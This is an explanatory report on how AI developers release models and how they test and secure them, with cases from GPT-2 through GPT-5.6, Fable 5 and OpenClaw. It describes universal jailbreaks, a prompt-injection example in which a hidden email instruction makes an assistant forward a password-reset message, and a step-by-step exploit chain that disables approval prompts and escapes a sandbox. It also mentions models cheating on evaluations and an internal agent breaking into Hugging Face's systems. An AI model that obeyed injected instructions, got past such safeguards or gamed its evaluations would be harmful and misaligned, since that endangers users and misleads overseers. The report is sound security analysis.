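# How AI developers release their models: speed, stages, openness and security

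## Release choices and the security risks they affect

An AI developer's release strategy determines when other people may use a finished model, who may use it, and in what form. Some developers open a new model to everyone soon after finishing it, with at most a short period of limited access first (rapid public deployment). Others begin with a small group and widen access in steps, so that what they learn at one step can change or delay the next (staged release). Developers also choose whether to keep the model on their own computers and let customers send it requests over the internet, or to publish it for anyone to download. The strategy affects how many flaws remain at launch, who can exploit them, and whether attackers or defenders get a new capability first.

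Debates about release often confuse timing, which is how soon a model becomes available, with openness, which is how much control the developer gives up by releasing it. A slow release can still be very open. In 2019 OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 for most of a year and then let anyone download it. Other releases are fast but closed, as when a company opens a chatbot to the public on the day it announces it but never lets anyone have a copy of the model. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to test, patch or prepare. Keeping control lets the developer act on what it learns after launch, as long as nobody else has a copy.

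### The ladder of access

A developer's control over a model depends mostly on who holds its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted five years of systems into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. "Staged" fits oddly in that list because it describes a change over time, which can lead to any of the other levels. For security purposes, four levels are enough: internal use, selected partners, hosted public access, and downloadable weights.

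At the most restricted stage, internal deployment, only the developer's own staff use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The developer can log every request, retrain the model or switch it off. Outsiders cannot study the model, so they cannot catch the developer's mistakes. A model kept in-house can still affect people outside the company. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recounts that OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that developers use to prevent harm.

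At the next level of openness, the developer gives access to selected partners. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, at this level, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that outside researchers had to use public models instead. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admits more users. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), OpenAI checks the identity of people who want help with risky security work, and has expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Some of them can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer requests. This is a form of tiered access, in which different classes of user get different safeguards. The developer knows who its users are and can cut any of them off, provided they use the model on its computers. If partners receive copies, the developer mostly has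 to trust them. Solaiman calls gating of downloads technically unreliable, because a recipient can send the weights to someone else.

Hosted public access lets anyone use a model, usually through a chat page or an API, while the developer keeps the weights. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the developer can still update filters, watch for patterns of abuse, revoke access, or shut the system down. A fix reaches every user at once. Users still find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a determined customer can train a rival model on the hosted model's answers. Hosting also has drawbacks for users, since the provider may see what they type and can withdraw a model they depend on.

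A developer that releases downloadable weights (open weights) loses all of those controls. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces how users retrain the model, strip its safeguards, compress it, merge it with other models and upload the results, with no information flowing back to the developer. Safety tests on the original do not carry over to these modified versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible. A few developers, such as the collective EleutherAI with its GPT-J model, also publish the training data and code. This helps researchers but makes little difference to recall, because the developer lost the ability to recall the model when it released the weights.

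### Four dates for each release

"Release date" can refer to several events. Commey proposes recording four dates: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a particular actor can put the model to effective use. The table applies this scheme to five releases that Commey compares. Most of the hardware estimates for the two older server-scale models come from *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which priced Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-centre chips at roughly $25,000 and $32,000 each.

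| Model and developer | Announcement | Wait for the largest weights | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | 264 days | An ordinary computer, slowly |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | None | At least eight H100s for the largest version |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | None | Eight H200s for V3, the model underneath it; a personal computer for small derivatives |
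| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | None | One 80 GB chip, or 16 GB of memory for the smaller version |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 11 days | At least 64 accelerator chips, by Moonshot's advice |

Commey chose the five to illustrate different paths, so they should not be read as an industry average, but they do show why one date is not enough to describe a release. Kimi K3 was available to users of Moonshot's own service from the first day, so the eleven-day wait mattered only to people who wanted to run or modify it themselves. GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, still has no third date because OpenAI has hosted it since 2020 and never published the weights.

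The fourth date depends on the actor as well as the model. A cloud company could run Kimi K3 the afternoon the weights appeared, while a small hospital might never be able to. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability from its accessibility, which includes hardware and money, technical ease of use, and how well the system suits the task. If a capable model has no usable interface and thin documentation, many people who could legally download it won't be able to use it.

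Commey expresses the point as a formula. Suppose an actor needs time ℓ after publication to get the weights working, and time T to find a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives about the same capability. The actor then has the capability at min(T, ℓ), so publishing the weights speeds that actor up only if ℓ is shorter than T. A spy agency that already has something as good gains nothing from the download, while a teenager with no other route can get the capability from it if the model runs on a home computer or someone else hosts a copy cheaply.

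### Three kinds of security risk

People who argue about whether a release is "safe" may be worried about different risks. One is flaws in the AI product itself. A chatbot or coding assistant is software with accounts, stored conversations and often permission to act on a user's behalf, and any of these can have bugs. An attacker might read another customer's chats, or hide instructions in a web page that an assistant then obeys. The victims are mostly the product's users. Timing matters a lot for this risk because a rushed launch leaves less time for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to break a system to find its flaws. If the developer hosts the product, it can fix flaws after launch by patching the one copy that everybody uses.

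A separate risk is that people misuse a model that works as designed, for example to write phishing emails or malware. The victims may never have used the model themselves. Openness matters more for this risk because the developer controls access to a hosted model, whereas someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Delaying a release does little unless the developer or the likely victims use the time to prepare.

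The third risk is that a model speeds up the discovery of flaws in other people's software, such as browsers or banking systems. The worst of these are zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. This risk overlaps with misuse, but keeping bad users out is only a partial remedy, because another model can find the same flaw until someone repairs it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) explains why giving both sides the same model at the same time favours the attacker. Building and testing a patch takes more steps than turning the flaw into a weapon, so the same improvement in AI shortens the defender's whole job by less. This is the case for a defenders-first window, when selected defenders can use a model before the public can.

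### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes a continuation to any text, but declined to publish the full version because it feared misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI instead published a version 8% the size of the full model. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to keep that group small for a while and give the field time for discussion.

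OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. In May it began calling this a staged release, which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (individual weights), had come out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals were meant to let researchers weigh risks and benefits before the next size came out. Partners at four institutions got the large models early. Cornell tested whether readers believed the output, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the generated text.

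Some measurements made between stages informed OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model, as staged release is meant to allow. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of Cornell's readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Cornell's later survey gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

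*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reports that some researchers dismissed the staged release of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had rebuilt GPT-2 and published the result, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help, but considered the approach a useful precedent.

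The objection that others could replicate GPT-2 has held up well. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. The delay therefore mainly restricted people who lacked the money or skill to build a substitute. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model, partly to complete its staged-release experiment. That finding is hard to interpret, because staging may have prevented some misuse or there may have been very little to prevent.

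### Hosting, structured access and leaks

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped publishing weights in stages and instead offered the model through an API in a private beta (OpenAI, 2020). It reviewed customers' applications before they went live and cut off uses such as harassment and spam. OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping the weights: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most small organisations to run, and hosting let it respond to misuse, which it could not do after releasing the weights. Only the third reason concerns security, so GPT-3 is weak evidence that concern about misuse alone leads companies to host models instead of releasing their weights.

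*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the theory behind this arrangement. Model weights are information that people can copy, but they also work as a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Doing this safely requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Both sets are much easier to enforce on a hosted model, because users have no file to alter.

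By this standard, GPT-2 had no structured access. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure, which means holding back some information and publishing the rest. He thinks this approach has a basic defect, because any amount of information that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. Microsoft researchers had this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They were worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate anything until they found replacement code online, which gave them the full model. GPT-2's small versions had a similar problem because they were worse at every task, including harmless ones.

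The LLaMA leak showed what can go wrong when a release is neither fully closed nor fully open. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought the model had landed in "the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Meta defended its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Earlier, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion had meant to host it first and publish it later, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosting began, according to Solaiman.

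### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a larger model that anybody could download. OpenAI could not take back a model it had published; it could only decline to publish the next one. When developers moved to hosting their models, they could often release a single model in stages by admitting more users or adding features. A company may start with a few security firms and then admit paying customers, or offer plain chat first and add fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) later. It can also withdraw access or features.

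The newer sense is looser, and a company could apply it to almost any preview. A more useful test is whether the developer monitors each stage and would delay the next one because of what it finds. OpenAI's stated plan met that test in August 2019, when the company wrote that a partner's findings or actual misuse could still change its plan for the full model. A stage can also achieve less when the new model is only slightly more capable than those already public. A limited launch may still reveal bugs in the product, but would-be attackers can already use a similar model and lose little by waiting.

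The main objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies, since the developer of a hosted model decides who gets to use it first. Shevlane replies that downloads do not spread power as evenly as people assume. He argues that selling handcuffs more widely would not spread the power to arrest, and that someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it. That is fair, but it leaves the companies in charge until a government or some other outside body sets the rules, as Shevlane largely accepts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested one such body, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early users. One reason was that auditors who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

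## What testing before release finds and misses

Before releasing a model, a developer tries to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, a family of three models that it opened to the public on 9 July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests, describes most of the process. Much of the testing focused on the flagship model, Sol.

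### The tests that GPT-5.6 went through

Developers first evaluate a model's capabilities by setting it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and counting how many it completes. OpenAI compares the results with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It rated all three models High, one level below Critical, for both hacking and biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards to match. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested.

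AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual cap on computing power during a test changes how capable a model appears. A tight cap can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating makes a model look stronger than it is. The evaluation group METR measured how long a software task Sol could complete alone, but detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result robust.

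OpenAI also tried to predict how Sol would behave with ordinary users. It took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, replaced the last answer with one from Sol, and had software label the new answers. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would break the company's harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also ran it on GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record. For banned content, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The method works well for problems that are common among existing users, but it cannot show how Sol would respond to an attack that nobody has tried.

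Red-teaming looks for those attacks. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. These work on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI tried the best attack it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and ran the same attack again, and it never succeeded. This is good evidence that the repair stopped this attack, but weaker evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI knew what this one looked like when it made the repair.

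Four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June, 36 days before the public launch. OpenAI gave them information that a real attacker would not have, including live feedback on how the filters had labelled a prompt and the reasoning of the model that reviews suspicious conversations. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch.

AISI had similar access, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often developing them within hours. Some let the model carry out long automated jobs, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

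OpenAI released the model anyway. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report, and the company judged the safeguards sufficient. At the US government's request, it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a few partners, then opened the models to everyone 13 days later. OpenAI assumes that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find, and to have other layers of protection catch people who find one. AISI's results are hard to reconcile with the first aim, although a team without inside information would presumably have needed longer. One of the other layers, the monitoring system, caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky hacking cases on a deliberately difficult test set.

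### Why launch exposes what testers missed

Weeks of testing can miss a flaw that the public finds in a day. Suppose a model has one serious flaw that takes 10,000 tester-hours to find on average. If every hour of testing has the same small chance of finding it, the probability that nobody has found it after T hours is e^(−T/10,000). Ten people working full time for five weeks put in 2,000 hours and have an 82% chance of missing it.

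If 100,000 people each spend six minutes trying to break the model on launch day, they put in 10,000 hours of probing, and there is a 63% probability that somebody finds the flaw. Even if the public is no more skilled than the testers, it is more likely to find the flaw because it spends five times as many hours looking. A developer could get the same 63% probability from a limited release stage in which 500 partners probe for 20 hours each. It could also choose partners who are likely to report what they find, whereas a stranger might sell the flaw or use it.

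Real models have many flaws, and some are much harder to find than others. The table applies the same formula to three of them.

| Average time to find the flaw | Chance that 2,000 tester-hours miss it | Chance that 10,000 public hours then find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 14% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 hours | 82% | 63% |
| 100,000 hours | 98% | 10% |

Testing mostly removes the flaws that are easy to find. The remaining ones are harder to find, so the rate of discovery falls over time even if everybody keeps working equally hard. The formula's assumption of a constant rate therefore fails for a whole set of flaws, and it can also fail for a single flaw. Testers who share a background tend to repeat each other's ideas, which makes their second thousand hours less likely to find the flaw than their first. But testers may also get faster as they learn how the safeguards work, which OpenAI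 gives as a reason for using the same outside teams launch after launch.

The example also assumes that testers are as able as attackers. If inside information makes testers five times as fast, their 2,000 hours equal 10,000 hours of an attacker's work, and the chance of a miss drops from 82% to 37%. If the flaw shows up only in a language that none of the testers speaks, they will miss it however long they work. Partners in a limited release also need to look for flaws deliberately. OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A partner who uses the model for routine work may notice bugs, but adds very little to the hours spent looking for jailbreaks.

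AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 also differs from the example because AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed the old ones. This suggests that the model had many flaws, each fairly easy to find. If a jailbreak takes ten hours to find on average, 2,000 hours of testing will almost certainly find it. But with many such flaws, more testing helps only if the fixes block whole families of attack, so that the next jailbreak takes longer to find.

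### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described the tests as shorter and less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testing took six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. All three articles repeat the *Financial Times*'s anonymous sources, so their agreement adds no independent support.

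Public documents from the same spring give similar evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it opened the model to users. METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. When a developer publishes this information late, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the testing was also late.

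By this measure, the five weeks that outside teams had with GPT-5.6 were an improvement on the low point of 2025, but still much shorter than the six months for GPT-4. Calendar time is a poor guide to effort now that developers can automate testing. OpenAI could run thousands of chips at once and use 700,000 GPU-hours in days. Some problems still take time to appear, however. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its own staff use the model widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic was concerned about long jobs on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a short test.

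Outside testers can also lose access altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give AISI its new model Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic had previously given AISI models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and data from its filters, and AISI's findings had led to changes in the defences. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late to change the safeguards before launch.

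By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from that month has the best figures on how much effort a jailbreak takes, comparing two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards required a new attack and took over seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

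That improvement applied to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harms. AISI found that a model's resistance to attack depended on how much work the company had put into its defences and had almost no relationship to how capable the model was.

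The newest figure, "within hours" for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, can't be compared directly with the seven hours of 2025. The recent tests concerned hacking, where defenders need to make many of the same requests as attackers, and AISI could see OpenAI's filters at work. Still, expert attackers have not yet needed weeks to break a leading model in any of these published results.

### The flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards

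Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but with much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. It had also tested them internally and then run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. SecurityWeek reports that the bounty ran to over 1,000 hours and turned up no universal jailbreak.

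If the 1,000 hours were tester-hours and testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, only jailbreaks that take less than about 330 hours to find on average. Users of a popular model can together spend that many hours probing it within minutes of its launch.

Within three days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. CyberScoop mentions another researcher who claimed a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded to the report with an order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

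Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, and sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak can get some of these requests through without unlocking anything dangerous, and Anthropic thought Amazon's had done so. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

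Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further than existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021 would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

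The scale makes sense, but Anthropic drafted it after the incident and has an interest in low scores for its own products, so outside opinion is more useful. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, thought the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it showed ordinary defensive work and no bypass. The researchers had used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so the experiment did not show that Fable 5 would find new flaws for an attacker.

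Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Only the second prediction held up. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says testers from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* records complaints about this within days of the model's return on 1 July.

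The fix covered every user as soon as the model was available again. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report further jailbreaks. As of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

### The case for learning from release

Developers often defend releasing a model with known imperfections as iterative deployment, which means releasing it carefully, watching what happens, and improving it. OpenAI describes its version as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". It launched GPT-5.6 with filters that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and planned to loosen them where they interfere with legitimate work.

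OpenAI concedes that no evaluation can cover every product set-up, multi-step attack and real workflow. It is nearly impossible to learn in a laboratory how often a filter interferes with legitimate programming work, and OpenAI used the preview of GPT-5.6 partly to find that out. Releasing models also makes later tests much better. The simulation that predicted Sol's behaviour, for example, needed records of real conversations with an earlier model.

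The argument holds only if the developer can correct a mistake before it does too much damage. That is usually true of a filter that blocks too much, but much less true when a single successful misuse can cause serious harm. A patch cannot take back help the model has already given with malware or a pathogen, even if it stops the next person from getting that help.

In the earlier invented example, the public has a 63% chance of finding the flaw on the first day. If one hour of probing in every hundred comes from someone who would exploit the flaw quietly, the chance that such a person finds it first that day is about 0.6%. A company might reasonably accept that risk for a bug that reveals the titles of other people's chats, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic. The developer also learns nothing from someone who exploits a flaw quietly, so companies that rely on iterative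 deployment are slowest to learn from the most harmful discoveries.

OpenAI responds that severe harm takes many steps. An attack on a hardened computer system needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help when things went wrong. Each exchange gives the safeguards another chance to block the answer or flag the account. This is a good reason to worry less about jailbreaks that work only once, and it is why OpenAI concentrates on universal ones. But AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 kept working through long automated tasks, so for hacking at least, the defence depends heavily on monitoring that detects the attacker partway through.

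A developer can reduce the risk by first giving access to a small, vetted group and learning from their use. If vetting cuts hostile probing from one hour in 100 to one in 10,000, and the total hours spent looking stay the same, the chance that a hostile user finds the hypothetical flaw first falls from 0.6% to 0.006%. However, everyone else has to wait, and the group may not use the model as the public will.

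## Security flaws in newly launched AI products

The tests on GPT-5.6 mostly examined the model, but a hurried launch can also leave security flaws in the product around it, even if the model behaves well. A server may respond to unauthorized users, a third-party plug-in may contain malware, and an assistant that needs only one folder may have access to the whole disk.

### DeepSeek's open database

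The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The model quickly became popular, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. Nine days after the release, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to anyone on the internet.

Wiz started by listing DeepSeek's public addresses. It found about 30, and most looked harmless, such as a chat page and a status page. Two of them also accepted connections on ports (numbered channels into a server) that ordinary websites don't use. The ports led to a database with no password, which Wiz found within minutes. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and API keys, which are passwords that programs use. Any visitor could take full control of the database. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able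 to copy files from the server, but it went no further than listing the database's contents. DeepSeek fixed the flaw promptly after Wiz reported it.

The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, two weeks before R1 came out. The flaw may therefore have existed before the launch, which then gave outsiders a reason to look for security problems. The flaw was unrelated to the model. People who ran R1 on their own computers were safe from this leak because their chats never reached DeepSeek's servers.

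The same mistake happened a year later at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched on 28 January 2026. Within three days, it emerged that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

### Prompt injection and permissions

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as opening web pages or sending email, as well as answering questions. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the result agent hijacking. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the model's safeguards, hijacking is an attack on the user by a third party, and it can happen during a task as routine as summarizing email.

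The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore instructions in the email, but it still sometimes follows them. Databases had a similar problem with commands hidden in web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models.

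The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose an email contains hidden text telling an assistant to forward the user's latest password-reset message to an attacker. An assistant that can only read that email might produce a strange summary. One that can also search the inbox and send messages can forward the reset message, which could let the attacker take over the account. If an agent can run commands on the user's computer, a different hidden instruction can make it install malware.

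CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too, but not the other way round.

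### ChatGPT Agent and OpenClaw

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse and use websites for its user, on 17 July 2025. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and then red-teamed the released product. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI reported them. CAISI had not found the flaws before launch, but its early access probably helped it find them soon afterwards.

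OpenClaw had no such outside review when it became popular. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published this open-source agent in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and relies on a model such as Claude or GPT for its reasoning. It spread rapidly in January 2026, and many users gave it access to their messages and passwords and control of their machines.

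The security company depthfirst audited the code and found a way to take over a user's computer when the user visited one malicious web page. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The page opens OpenClaw's control panel with a link that contains the attacker's address.
2. The control panel saves that address, connects to it without asking, and sends along the token that proves the user's identity.
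3. The attacker's page uses the victim's browser to reach the copy of OpenClaw on the victim's machine, which accepts connections from any website.
4. With the stolen token, the attacker switches off the prompts that ask the user to approve dangerous commands, and moves the agent out of its sandbox (a sealed-off area meant to contain damage).
5. The attacker runs any command.

The attack worked because one token controlled both the agent and the protections around it, so the attacker didn't need to fool the model. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), OpenClaw fixed the flaw in a version released on 30 January. The new version prompts the user before connecting to a new address.

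Researchers soon found many more flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) from 31 January to 15 April. In the second half of February, 150 arrived in under two weeks, while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first batch. The largest group, 121, concerned the gateway that connects OpenClaw's parts and checks permissions. Another 119 concerned its links to messaging apps, where a recurring mistake was to identify trusted senders by details that a sender could change.

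Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. This doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because an advisory usually describes a particular bug that a programmer can patch. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads is hard to report in that form.

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 113 of 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of the OpenClaw agent, succeeded. The success rate was 86% for attempts to steal credentials such as passwords and keys, and 80% for attempts to send data out. Both kinds of attack depend on the agent having access to secrets and a way to transmit them.

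OpenClaw's users also had to install each fix themselves, whereas DeepSeek and OpenAI could each protect every user of their hosted services with one repair. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of over 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of which (about 3%) attackers could take over through known flaws. The number of exposed copies is weak evidence of how many attackers actually used.

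### Microsoft's retreat on Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers that would go on sale on 18 June. Recall takes frequent pictures of the user's screen so that the user can search for something they saw weeks ago. Within two weeks, security researchers including Kevin Beaumont had studied pre-release copies and shown that Recall kept the text from those pictures in an ordinary database, which malware running under the user's account could copy. The database might contain bank details, private messages, and anything else that had appeared on the screen.

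On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, encrypt the data, and require the user to prove their presence with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch and said volunteers in the Windows Insider testing programme would get the feature first. They got it in November, and the general release began in April 2025.

| Product | Launch | Flaw found | Finder | Who had to apply the fix |
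|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's hosted service | R1 on 20 January 2025 | Within 9 days | Wiz | DeepSeek |
| ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | The same month | CAISI | OpenAI |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | About two months later | depthfirst, and another researcher separately | Every user |
| Recall | Planned for 18 June 2024 | Before launch | Independent researchers | Microsoft, before release |

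Criticism forced Microsoft to delay the feature by ten months, which gave the company time to change the design before ordinary customers had years of screenshots on their disks. The critics could help because Microsoft had announced the feature four weeks before its planned launch and they could get working copies. They would not have had that chance if Microsoft had kept the feature secret until launch.

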